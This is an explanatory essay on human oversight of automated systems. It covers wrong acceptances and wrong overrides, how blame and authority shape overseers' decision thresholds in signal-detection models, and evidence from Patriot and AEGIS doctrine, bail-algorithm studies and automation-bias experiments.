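# Where oversight rules place responsibility, and the errors human overseers then make

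## What overseers are told, what they answer for, and the two ways they can be wrong

Human oversight of automation means keeping a person in a position to accept, stop or change what an automated system does or recommends. This person, the *overseer*, may be a pilot watching an autopilot, a radar operator on a warship, a driver with lane-keeping switched on, or a programmer reviewing code that an AI model wrote. An employer, a regulator or a navy has already given the overseer some idea, through rules, training and looser expectations, of how far to rely on the system and what they will answer for if things go badly. That guidance is an *oversight doctrine*. Some of it is written in manuals, but overseers also learn a good deal of it from what instructors drill and whom the organisation last punished.

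### Four outcomes and two errors

Take any single output of an automated system. It is right or wrong, and the overseer either lets it stand or overrides it.

| | Overseer lets it stand | Overseer overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| **System right** | Correct use | Wrong override |
| **System wrong** | Wrong acceptance | Correct override |

"Output" has to include the absence of an alert. When a collision alarm doesn't sound, its silence amounts to a report that the way is clear, and a driver who relies on that silence has accepted the report.

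Most of the vocabulary in this field describes wrong acceptances, the bottom left cell. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, distinguishes two forms of this error. In an *omission error*, the person fails to act because the system raised no alert, as when a pharmacist misses a dangerous combination of drugs that the software did not flag. In a *commission error*, the person follows a wrong instruction, as when the pharmacist dispenses a wrong dose that the software recommended.

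*Automation bias* is one explanation of wrong acceptances: the overseer used the system's output in place of checking. An overseer who checked carefully and was still mistaken falls in the same cell of the table, so a wrong acceptance alone does not show automation bias. *Complacency* is a slackening of attention to the system. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments and finds that complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not cure it. *Overreliance* is a newer and broader word, common in work on language models. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses it for something people do, such as accepting a wrong answer, and distinguishes it from trust, which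 is a state of mind. A person can distrust a system and still go along with it to save time.

There are fewer terms for wrong overrides. Parasuraman and Riley, in a 1997 paper whose terms the field still uses, distinguished *misuse* (relying on automation too much) from *disuse* (neglecting it), and traced disuse mostly to false alarms. Suppose a fault turns up in one check out of a thousand, and an alarm catches every real fault but also goes off in one per cent of the healthy checks. About ten in every eleven alarms will then be false. A crew that learns to ignore the alarm will usually be right, but will wrongly override it when the fault is real. A later term, *algorithm aversion*, covers people who reject a machine's advice even when they have evidence that it beats the alternatives.

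*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes a real case of each error. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a malfunctioning navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground. Paper-mill operators made the opposite error when they rejected automated controllers and lost much of the controllers' potential benefit. A grounding leads to an inquiry, but a mill running slightly below its potential probably does not.

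Counting the two kinds of error takes care, because wrong acceptances are a share of the system's wrong outputs and wrong overrides are a share of its right ones. If a system produces 1,000 outputs and 50 are wrong, its *base rate* of error is five per cent. An overseer who lets through a fifth of the wrong outputs makes 10 wrong acceptances. If the same overseer also rejects two per cent of the right outputs, they make 19 wrong overrides. So when a system is usually right, a low rate of wrong overrides can produce more errors than a much higher rate of wrong acceptances.

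Where an overseer's decisions fall in the table depends on the base rate, the overseer's *threshold* and the overseer's *discrimination*. The threshold is how likely an error must seem before the overseer steps in. Discrimination is how well the overseer can tell right outputs from wrong ones. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires better discrimination.

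### Authority is not blame

An oversight doctrine assigns authority and blame, which organisations tend to conflate. *Authority* is about whose judgement should prevail when the overseer and the system disagree, while *blame* is about who is penalised, formally or informally, after a bad outcome.

Authority and blame can be separated by a device as simple as a satnav. In March 2009 Robert Jones, a professional driver, followed his satnav up a steep, narrow path in West Yorkshire until his BMW hung over the edge of a 100-foot cliff. He said he had kept going when the device showed the footpath as a road. Magistrates convicted him of driving without due care and attention, and the fine and costs came to nearly £900, as Murphy (2009) reported in *Driver fined after satnav nearly takes him over cliff*. Jones formally had both the authority and the blame, since he could have stopped at any point.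 The court still held him responsible even though he had, in practice, let the satnav decide where to go.

A delivery firm that issues satnavs to its drivers could make that arrangement official with two rules, one about who chooses the route and one about who is held responsible if the route is bad. The first rule doesn't determine the second, so there are four possible combinations.

| | Driver pays for a bad route | Firm pays for a bad route |
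|---|---|---|
| **Driver may choose another route** | Human decides, human answers | Human decides, organisation answers |
| **Driver must follow the device** | System decides, human answers | System decides, organisation answers |

The driver in the bottom left cell answers for the device's mistakes when obeying it and breaks a rule when disobeying it. Better judgement is of little use to a driver whom the firm forbids to act on it. Few organisations would probably choose this combination deliberately, but it can arise when a system becomes good enough that everyone expects people to follow it, while the rules about who answers for mistakes stay the same.

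An overseer can be held responsible for how things turned out (*outcome accountability*) or for how he or she reached the decision, including which checks were made, in what order, and on what evidence (*process accountability*). Under process accountability, a driver who could show that he had compared the device with the road signs would not be blamed, even if the van ended up in a river.

### The hypothesis, and the two air-defence systems behind it

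The hypothesis has two parts. The *trust claim* is that overseers who are told the system is right become passive and wrongly accept its outputs more often. One reason to expect this, from Ibrahim and colleagues, is that an organisation that treats an AI system as authoritative signals to its staff that checking is unnecessary. The *blame claim* is that overseers who bear all the blame wrongly override the system more often, because they would rather trust themselves than answer for a machine's mistake.

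The CSET study by Kahn and colleagues, which compares the US Army's Patriot with the US Navy's AEGIS, is the clearest source for the pairing. Patriot is a ground-based battery that shoots down missiles and aircraft, and AEGIS does similar work from ships. Both follow objects by radar and guide interceptors towards them, and their operating modes match closely. In the most manual mode, a person examines each radar track and labels it friend, unknown or hostile. Either system can also label tracks itself, or identify the threats and leave the firing to a person. In the most automatic mode, the system fires at anything that meets preset conditions unless a person stops it.

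The services ran these similar machines under different doctrines. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the Army had trained its operators to trust the system's software. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, points out a reason for doing so, which is that operators who control the automation too tightly could be overwhelmed in an attack by many missiles at once. The Army's doctrine had also changed over time. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, recalls that the Army's guidance ruled out the automatic mode when it first fielded Patriot in 1984, and that the Army embraced it only after the 1991 Gulf War.

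The Navy relied more on its people. On an AEGIS ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do it by hand even while the system is in an autonomous mode. In a 1991 manual, the Navy warned trainees that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be malfunctioning. Kahn and colleagues call the Army's approach a bias towards the system and the Navy's a bias towards the human. They link the Army's bias to the Patriot crews' shooting down of two friendly aircraft in 2003, and the Navy's to the USS *Vincennes* crew's destruction in 1988 of an Iranian airliner that, according to Kahn and colleagues, AEGIS had identified correctly.

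This argument is persuasive about authority but much weaker about blame. The evidence that the Navy put the onus on its sailors is a passage in the same 1991 manual about never-ending training and "total commitment", which reads more like exhortation than a rule about who gets punished. The manual also appeared three years after the *Vincennes* fired, so it is not evidence of what that crew had learned, and its caution about faulty equipment may be a response to the disaster. The Army also blamed its own people. Hawley reports that a board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for a Patriot officer who had failed to stop one of the 2003 engagements, which is close to the bottom left cell of the delivery firm's table. The two services therefore differed clearly in where they put authority, but perhaps hardly at all in where they put blame.

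Kahn and colleagues point to extreme stress to explain the *Vincennes* crew's error, and do not argue that fear of blame misled the crew. That claim extends their comparison and needs its own evidence.

### What would count as evidence

The cleanest test of the trust claim would give two groups of overseers the same system with identical errors, tell one group that the system is reliable and the other that it is unproven, and count wrong acceptances and wrong overrides in each. Finding no difference in wrong acceptances would count against the claim. If the group told that the system is reliable made more wrong acceptances but fewer wrong overrides, the instruction would have lowered their threshold for accepting its output, which may be sensible when the system is good. Establishing *passive* over-trust would also take evidence that these overseers checked less and were worse at telling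 correct outputs from incorrect ones.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment close to this design, in which 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. The cadets then received advice from what they believed was either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and separately randomised whether the advice was right. Cadets changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of cases when they believed the adviser was well tested and in 4.6 per cent when they did not. Among 702 members of the public of similar age and education, who had done the same task three years earlier, the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 per cent.

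One sentence about testing nearly doubled the cadets' willingness to give way, but made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust. It would be outside a laboratory, where testing usually does go with accuracy, but in this experiment the description carried no information about whether the advice was right. The switching rates also combine good advice with bad, so on their own they show a change in acceptance but not whether errors changed. Since no cadet faced a penalty for a wrong answer, the experiment provides no evidence for or against the blame claim.

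Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. If they are right, a doctrine of scepticism will not eliminate wrong acceptances, but a doctrine of trust might still add to them by making the bias worse. Only a comparison of error rates under different instructions can settle whether it does.

To test the blame claim, the experimenter would hold the system and its description constant and vary only what the overseer answers for. The claim predicts more wrong overrides among overseers who carry the blame. It would be wrong if wrong overrides stayed level or, more interestingly, if blame made people look harder and reduced both kinds of error. There is also reason to expect the opposite effect. In setting up the West Point experiment, Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame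 harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. An overseer who fears blame may therefore prefer whichever choice looks like doing nothing. When a system acts unless someone stops it, doing nothing means letting it proceed, so heavy blame could produce more wrong acceptances.

Accident records cannot replace experiments of this kind, because investigators start from a bad outcome and work backwards. The Defense Science Board reported 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot fire units in the 2003 Iraq war, so there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. Two shootdowns resulted. The records of those shootdowns do not include how often crews correctly left a friendly aircraft alone or caught a false track before anything happened. Without such counts, an accident can show that a kind of error is possible under a given doctrine, but not whether the doctrine made that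 error more common.

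## How blame changes an overseer's threshold and effort: a model with numbers

A little arithmetic makes the blame claim precise enough to test. Suppose an overseer cares only about avoiding penalties, which may be anything from dismissal to a manager's irritation. A wrong override costs the overseer c_o, a wrong acceptance costs c_a, and a right decision costs nothing. After looking at an output, the overseer thinks it is wrong with probability p. Letting it stand then carries an expected penalty of p × c_a, and overriding it carries an expected penalty of (1 − p) × c_o. Overriding is the cheaper choice when p × c_a is greater than (1 − p) × c_o, which rearranges to:

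p > c_o / (c_o + c_a)

The fraction on the right is the overseer's threshold. If the two penalties are equal, it is 50 per cent, so the overseer steps in when an error is more likely than not. If the penalty for a wrong override is five times the penalty for a wrong acceptance, the threshold rises to 5/6, or 83 per cent. If the penalty for a wrong acceptance is twenty times the penalty for a wrong override, it falls to 1/21, just under 5 per cent.

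Only the ratio of the penalties affects the threshold, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. Making overseers answer in full for every mistake therefore gives them no reason, by itself, to override more. The claim that blame increases overriding needs a further assumption, that wrong acceptances become more heavily penalised relative to wrong overrides. This could happen if overseers who follow the system can normally pass some of the blame to its designers, and a rule that puts all the blame on the overseer prevents them from doing so.

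### From a threshold to a count of errors

How many errors a given threshold produces depends on discrimination, which is how well people can tell two things apart. Signal detection theory separates this from how ready they are to give one answer. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, illustrates the difference with two people who try to recognise faces they have seen before. The first gets 84 per cent of both the old and the new faces right. The second recognises 98 per cent of the old faces but also calls half of the new ones old. The first has more right answers overall, 84 per cent against 74, but the two discriminate equally well and differ only in how ready they are to say "old".

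In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply the theory to people who look for errors in AI output. These overseers have to tell wrong outputs from right ones. In the model, each output leaves the overseer with some degree of suspicion, x. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap because some errors look right and some right answers look odd. In the simplest version, suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in each group. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"), the usual measure of discrimination. A d′ of zero means that the overseer cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones at all.

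Setting x at zero midway between the curves puts the centre for right outputs at −d′/2 and the centre for wrong outputs at +d′/2. The overseer overrides whenever x exceeds a cutoff, k, and the cutoff with the lowest expected penalty comes from two formulas:

β = ((1 − b) / b) × (c_o / c_a)

k = ln β / d′

Here b is the base rate of error and ln is the natural logarithm. The overseer should override only when this degree of suspicion is at least β times as likely for a wrong output as for a right one. This ratio β is higher when errors are rarer and when wrong overrides have worse consequences. These formulas are equivalent to the threshold rule, because p passes the threshold exactly when x passes k.

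The system again produces 50 wrong outputs in 1,000, and the overseer has a d′ of 2. With b at 0.05, (1 − b)/b is 19. With equal penalties, β is also 19, and the cutoff is its natural logarithm, 2.94, divided by d′, or 1.47. The curve for wrong outputs is centred at 1, so the cutoff is 0.47 standard deviations above the centre. About 68 per cent of the curve falls below the cutoff, so the overseer lets through about 34 of the 50 errors. The curve for right outputs is centred at −1, so the cutoff is 2.47 standard deviations above that centre. Only 0.67 per cent of this curve lies above the cutoff, so the overseer rejects about 6 of the 950 right outputs. The same steps give the other rows.

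| Penalties | d′ | β | Cutoff k | Wrong acceptances (of 50) | Wrong overrides (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2 | 19 | 1.47 | 34.1 | 6.4 |
| Wrong override costs 5 times as much | 2 | 95 | 2.28 | 45.0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong acceptance costs 20 times as much | 2 | 0.95 | −0.03 | 7.6 | 156.7 |
| Equal | 3 | 19 | 0.98 | 15.1 | 6.2 |
| Wrong acceptance costs 20 times as much | 3 | 0.95 | −0.02 | 3.2 | 65.6 |

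Even with equal penalties and fairly good discrimination, the overseer misses two errors in three without being negligent, because when 95 per cent of outputs are right, a moderately suspicious one is still probably right. With heavy blame for overriding, the overseer catches only 5 errors in 50. With heavy blame for accepting errors, the overseer catches 26 more than under equal penalties, but also makes 150 more wrong overrides.

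Whether the extra wrong overrides are worth accepting depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If an uncaught error does twenty times as much harm as a wrong override, the overseer with 157 wrong overrides causes less than half the harm of the one with 6 (309 units against 688). If the two errors are equally harmful, the overseer with 157 causes about four times as much harm as the other. So a rise in wrong overrides under blame is not by itself evidence that blame has distorted anyone's judgement. Blame distorts judgement when the ratio of the penalties doesn't match the ratio of the harms. Where overseers used to be protected from blame if they followed the system, removing that protection might correct an earlier mismatch.

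The same formula includes the overseer's belief about how often the system errs. Suppose the penalties are equal but a manager tells the overseer that the system errs one time in a hundred, when the true rate is five in a hundred. The overseer then uses a β of 99, lets through 45 errors and wrongly overrides about 0.5 times. Penalizing overrides five times as heavily gives almost exactly the same result. An investigator who has only the error counts cannot tell whether misplaced trust or fear of overriding produced them.

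### Effort can reduce both errors

Better checking raises d′, while shifting the cutoff does not. An overseer might check better by reading the source document or running a test instead of judging by appearance. In the case with the twenty-fold penalty, raising d′ from 2 to 3 reduces wrong acceptances from about 8 to 3 and wrong overrides from 157 to 66.

Blame can motivate this effort. The unit here is the smaller of the two penalties. If both penalties are one unit, raising d′ from 2 to 3 reduces the overseer's total penalty over the 1,000 outputs by about 19 units. If the penalty for a wrong acceptance rises to 20 units, the reduction is about 179, so checking harder is worth about nine times as much to the overseer. If instead the penalty for a wrong override rises to 5 units, the reduction is only 16, because an overseer who will accept nearly everything has little use for better evidence.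 Raising both penalties in proportion makes checking more worthwhile without changing the threshold.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) isolates the role of effort. In its model, a person either accepts an AI system's answer or solves the problem independently, with a reward γ for a correct result, a penalty β (not the β above) for an incorrect one, and a deduction λ for the effort of solving. Solving has the higher expected payoff only if the person's chance of being right exceeds the AI's by more than λ/(γ + β). If the reward and penalty are both 1 and λ is 0.1, the person has to be more than five percentage points more accurate than the AI for solving to be worthwhile. Raising the penalty to 9 cuts that margin to one point. Some wrong acceptances therefore come from people who were more likely than the AI to be right but reasonably decided that the improvement didn't justify the effort.

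The motive for effort weakens as the system improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) describes Bastani and Cachon's result that, under certain payment schemes, the cost of sustaining human effort can grow rapidly as AI accuracy rises. In the worked example, if only 5 of the 1,000 outputs are wrong instead of 50, raising d′ from 2 to 3 saves an overseer with equal penalties about 1.3 units, down from 19. To keep the motive as strong as before, the organisation would have to multiply the penalties by more than fourteen.

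Besides motive, overseers need time to check, information that the system's output does not already contain, and the skill to use it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that the errors must be detectable and the available interventions must work, and warn against arrangements that give people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm. An overseer who lacks these things can respond to blame only by moving the threshold. For example, someone with a d′ of zero who is penalised twenty times as heavily for a wrong acceptance as for a wrong rejection should reject all 1,000 outputs, since the 5 per cent base rate is above the 4.8 per cent threshold.

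Experienced overseers can also have low discrimination. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied American judges who use an algorithm's predictions of misconduct when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. They found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most chose which recommendations to override no better than chance. Heavier penalties would be a poor remedy for such judges unless they also got better information.

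### When disagreeing with the system costs extra

According to the blame claim, fear of punishment makes people override too much. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) use the same threshold rule in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* but predict the opposite. Their decision-maker chooses between a safe action, such as jailing a defendant, and a risky one, such as release. A mistake made against the algorithm's recommendation carries an extra penalty, Δ. They suggest that this penalty could come from audits and lawsuits, or from the ordinary tendency to feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain, with gains and losses measured against the recommendation.

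Suppose a judge faces a penalty of 1 for wrongly jailing someone and 4 for wrongly releasing someone. The judge then jails when the risk of misconduct exceeds 1/(1 + 4), or 20 per cent. If the algorithm recommends jail, and wrongly releasing someone against that recommendation adds a further penalty of 5, the threshold for jailing drops to 1/(1 + 4 + 5), or 10 per cent. A judge who puts the risk at 15 per cent, perhaps after hearing the defendant answer questions in court, would have released the defendant without the added penalty but now jails them.

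McLaughlin and Spiess prove that raising Δ never reduces adherence to the recommendation and never improves decisions by the standard of the system's designer. A recommendation can even be worse than none if the penalty is heavy and the algorithm has much less information than the person. They propose that the algorithm sometimes withhold its recommendation, especially when the recommendation is uncertain, so that the person can use private knowledge without the extra risk. These results assume that the designer and the decision-maker otherwise agree about how bad each error is. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that where the two disagree, a penalty for deviating might improve decisions by moving them towards what the designer wants.

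They also consider a fixed burden on every deviation, right or wrong, such as a form the overseer has to fill in. Its effect differs from that of a penalty for failed deviations, which matters for organisations that want overrides to stay possible. The penalty does not deter someone who is certain that the system is wrong, because that person expects not to fail, but a large enough fixed burden can make people follow a recommendation they know is mistaken.

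Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, tested the idea on bail decisions in Kentucky. Judges there already had access to a prediction of each defendant's risk when, in June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation not to require money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. The recommendation followed mechanically from the prediction, so it gave no new information to a judge who had read the prediction. Albright compared cases that received the recommendation with high-risk cases that did not, before and after the change. Decisions not to require money bail rose by about 50 per cent in the low and moderate groups. Some of that rise could have come from judges who had ignored the predictions before the policy required them to consider them. After allowing for this, Albright estimates the effect of the recommendation itself at 30 to 40 per cent for cases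 near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

This is good evidence that recommendations change decisions without changing what people know about the case, but it is less conclusive about blame. Albright calls the results consistent with judges expecting a smaller share of the blame for a mistake made by following the recommendation. However, judges also learned from the policy what the state wanted them to do, and some may have complied for that reason. Both influences began on the same day in Kentucky, so their effects are hard to separate.

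### Errors that nobody discovers

An organisation can penalise only the errors that it finds out about. If v_o is the share of wrong overrides that come to light and v_a the share of wrong acceptances, the effective penalties are v_o × c_o and v_a × c_a, and the threshold becomes:

(v_o × c_o) / (v_o × c_o + v_a × c_a)

A rule that looks even-handed can therefore be very lopsided in practice. Suppose the organisation punishes both errors equally but discovers every wrong acceptance and only one wrong override in twenty. The overseer then weighs a wrong acceptance twenty times as heavily as a wrong override and, as in the earlier calculation, makes about 8 wrong acceptances and 157 wrong overrides. The organisation learns of all 8 wrong acceptances and about 8 of the wrong overrides, or about 16 errors in all. If the overseer had weighed both errors equally, there would have been about 40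 errors, and the organisation would have learned of about 34. Recorded errors would therefore fall by more than half while the true number rose from about 40 to 164.

Wrong overrides often leave less trace than wrong acceptances. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that nobody observes how a jailed defendant would have behaved outside, or how well a rejected job applicant would have performed. But this depends on the work. If overriding means stopping a production line, everyone notices the override, while a bad part that was accepted could fail years later in a customer's hands. The threshold rises when wrong acceptances are hard to see in this way.

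Elections hold judges accountable in an unusually visible way. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow the algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal shortly afterwards, and rates of pretrial misconduct changed little. This looks more like a temporary shift in threshold than better judgment of who was risky. It doesn't show whether the judges wanted to use the recommendation as protection from blame or feared releasing someone who would offend, because either motive would lead them to follow a recommendation to detain.

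### How much of the outcome is the overseer's

Blaming an overseer for an outcome seems to presuppose that the overseer had some influence over it. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, try to measure that influence. They separate role responsibility, meaning the duties for which an operator answers, from causal responsibility, meaning what the operator actually contributes. For a system that classifies things and leaves the final action to a person, their measure is:

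Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the action finally taken and Y is the system's classification. H(Z) is the entropy of Z, a standard measure of an observer's uncertainty about the action beforehand, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the classification. The operator's share is 0 if the operator always follows the system and 1 if the operator's action is unrelated to the system's output. Suppose that a system labels half of all objects as targets and the operator follows each label 95 per cent of the time. The initial uncertainty is 1 bit and about 0.29 bits remain after the label, so the operator's share is 29 per cent. If the operator follows each label 99 per cent of the time, the share is 8 per cent.

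Douer and Meyer then used signal detection theory to calculate the share of causal responsibility held by a fully informed and rational operator of a weapon system. It fell below 20 per cent once the machine's d′ was more than double the operator's, and close to zero once it was more than triple. An operator can therefore have formal authority over every shot and still contribute almost nothing, because it is rational to follow a much better classifier. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two laboratory experiments that broadly confirmed the predictions. However, participants who were poor at the task relied too little on a much better system, and so took on more causal responsibility than was optimal.

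The measure helps rebut the assumption that a human with a veto must be in control, but it has two weaknesses as a guide to who deserves blame. First, it measures the operator's influence regardless of whether that influence improves decisions, so an operator who ignores the system and tosses a coin scores 1, the maximum. In Douer and Meyer's own calculations, an operator facing a machine three times as sensitive has a share under 10 per cent when the two weigh errors similarly, but 40 to 50 per cent when their response criteria (the β above) differ by more than a factor of ten. Lopsided blame could produce such a difference and make the operator look more "responsible" while making decisions worse. Second, the measure is an average, so an operator who correctly stops one catastrophic launch in a thousand has a tiny share, even though preventing that launch is enough to justify the post.

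### Where the model breaks down

The model assumes that everyone agrees on which outputs are wrong. Langer and colleagues show that when overseers look for unfairness, someone must first choose a standard of fairness. A lending system might approve two groups at equal rates and still make more mistakes about one of them. A reviewer who checks approval rates and an auditor who checks mistakes will put the same decision in different cells of the error table. Blame may then make the reviewer check approval rates more carefully, which won't reveal the unequal mistakes.

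Inattention is a more basic problem, since a threshold applies only to outputs the overseer has looked at. Someone who skips a third of the 1,000 outputs will let through about 17 of the 50 errors, however well they judge the rest and however severe the penalty. Detection also tends to decline over a long watch, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) uses signal detection theory to study this decline, because one cannot tell from a falling detection rate alone whether people have become less able to spot a problem or more reluctant to report one.

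Habit probably makes real responses smaller than the calculated ones. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier research in which people shifted their cutoff in the direction an automated aid indicated, but by less than they should have. If people respond to blame in the same way, an overseer whose penalty for wrong acceptances rises twenty-fold might move the cutoff only half the calculated distance. That would give about 20 wrong acceptances and 40 wrong overrides, instead of the calculated 8 and 157. The bell curves are also a simplification. Wixted notes that real data often do not fit two curves of equal width.

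Finally, many organisations have several people check the same output. If two reviewers with equal penalties and a d′ of 2 judge independently, and either can override, they let through about 23 errors and make about 13 wrong overrides, compared with 34 and 6 for one reviewer. But each may check less carefully because the other is there, or expect to carry only half the blame, and both may fall for the same plausible mistake. The model doesn't include these effects because it describes one person weighing two penalties.

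## Overseers told to trust the system: laboratory studies and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

People can rely too heavily on an automated system even when nobody has told them to trust it. *Automation*, Skitka's report on research for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simplified version of a pilot's job on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press the correct button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. Each student faced 100 of these events over eight trials.

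Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. It handled 88 events correctly, failed to announce six, and for the other six gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Skitka's team had warned these students that the aid could fail in both ways. The team had also told them that the gauges and the map were always right, so a student who checked them could catch every failure.

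| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The clearest result is that the group used to prompts missed 41 per cent of the six unannounced events, while the other group missed 3 per cent. Both groups had the same gauges and map, and neither got a prompt for these events. The aided students also followed 65 per cent of the wrong instructions. Only one followed none, and almost a quarter followed all six.

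They still did better overall, because with the aid they gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the other 12. But a student who obeyed the aid without ever checking a gauge would have got 88 of the 100 events right, so the human check added almost nothing to what the aid could do alone. The students also didn't use the attention they saved on anything else. They tracked the target no better than the unaided group and found the work no easier.

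The students underestimated the aid. It announced 94 per cent of events, but they put the figure at 81 per cent, and they were similarly pessimistic about its instructions. This pessimism should have made them accept less of what the aid told them, so it can't explain their errors, though not looking can explain at least the missed events.

Afterwards the students rated how far the aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Those who gave higher ratings had made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for missed events and 0.66 for wrong instructions followed. This fits the idea that people stop checking once they feel that a machine has taken over the job. However, the students answered after the task, and some may have been describing how they had behaved. Experiments that assign responsibility beforehand are better evidence. Skitka also writes that the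 students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the correlations in her table show the opposite, with students who thought it gave more wrong instructions making fewer errors of both kinds.

Nobody had presented the aid as authoritative, so the experiment doesn't test the trust claim directly. It does provide a high baseline for accepting wrong outputs. When a crew trained to trust its equipment accepts a wrong output, a crew without that training might have done the same.

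### Orders to check, and early experience of failure

The obvious remedy is to order people to check. In another experiment with the same simulated flying task, Skitka gave 144 students, working alone or in pairs, one of three kinds of training. Some learned that they *could* verify the aid's instructions, and others that they *must*. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half the students, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with every instruction.

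The order to verify, the on-screen prompt and the presence of a second person made no significant difference. Students followed 3.84 of the six wrong instructions after ordinary training, 3.31 when ordered to verify and 2.59 after learning about the errors. Learning about the errors cut the number by about a third from ordinary training, but these students still followed more than 40 per cent of the wrong instructions, which supports Parasuraman and Manzey's view that training cannot prevent automation bias. None of the measures reduced missed events, perhaps because a wrong instruction gives a person something to check, whereas catching an unannounced event requires watching the gauges all the time. Skitka counted errors only where the aid had failed, so the results don't show whether the better-trained students also ignored more of its correct instructions.

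Another approach is to let people see the system fail early. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the figures themselves, to control which ones were wrong. Half the workers began with three wrong figures and half with three right ones. Everyone then checked the same seven tables, four with a wrong figure and three with a right one.

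The AI's early errors had no meaningful effect on wrong acceptances or wrong overrides. Beck and colleagues suggest that the workers may already have held firm views about AI, or may have judged each figure afresh. Workers who didn't notice the early errors would also have learned nothing from them, so this is a weak test of what trainees might learn if an instructor pointed out the system's failures.

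Attitudes to AI, which 1,230 of the workers had reported in a survey a week earlier, predicted performance better. More sceptical workers let fewer wrong figures through, rejected more correct ones, and were more accurate overall. This isn't yet a reason to recruit sceptics as overseers, because four of the seven figures (57 per cent) were wrong, and when most outputs are wrong, a little extra suspicion nearly always improves accuracy. With a system that is right 95 per cent of the time, the same attitude could produce more errors than it prevents.

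The experiment also included a fixed burden on overriding, of the kind that McLaughlin and Spiess analyse. Half the workers had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures, so they wrongly accepted more and wrongly rejected fewer. Beck and colleagues present this as a warning, which is justified if wrongly accepting a figure does more harm than wrongly rejecting one. But accuracy was 68 per cent with the burden and 66 per cent without it, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics. A chance of a bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers had no consistent effect either.

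The type of error made a much larger difference. Workers caught 82 per cent of the figures with altered digits and about 77 per cent of those from the wrong row or year, but only 31 per cent of those that broke the reporting rules, even though the rules were on their screens. Telling overseers how far to trust an AI will not help them much with errors they cannot recognise.

Results from students and online workers may exaggerate the problem. In a hiring experiment described in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants followed a severely biased AI's choices about 90 per cent of the time, but the applicants were invented. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no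 stake in the task, while all four that found no bias used experts on work that resembled their own. This pattern suggests that a professional crew with lives at stake would check its equipment more carefully.

### What Patriot crews had to do in Iraq

The Patriot crews of 2003 are a hard test of that expectation. They went to Iraq to stop ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal and so threaten the crew. The Defense Science Board found that they engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and counted eight successes and one probable success. In two further engagements they shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. So 2 of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units were against friendly aircraft.

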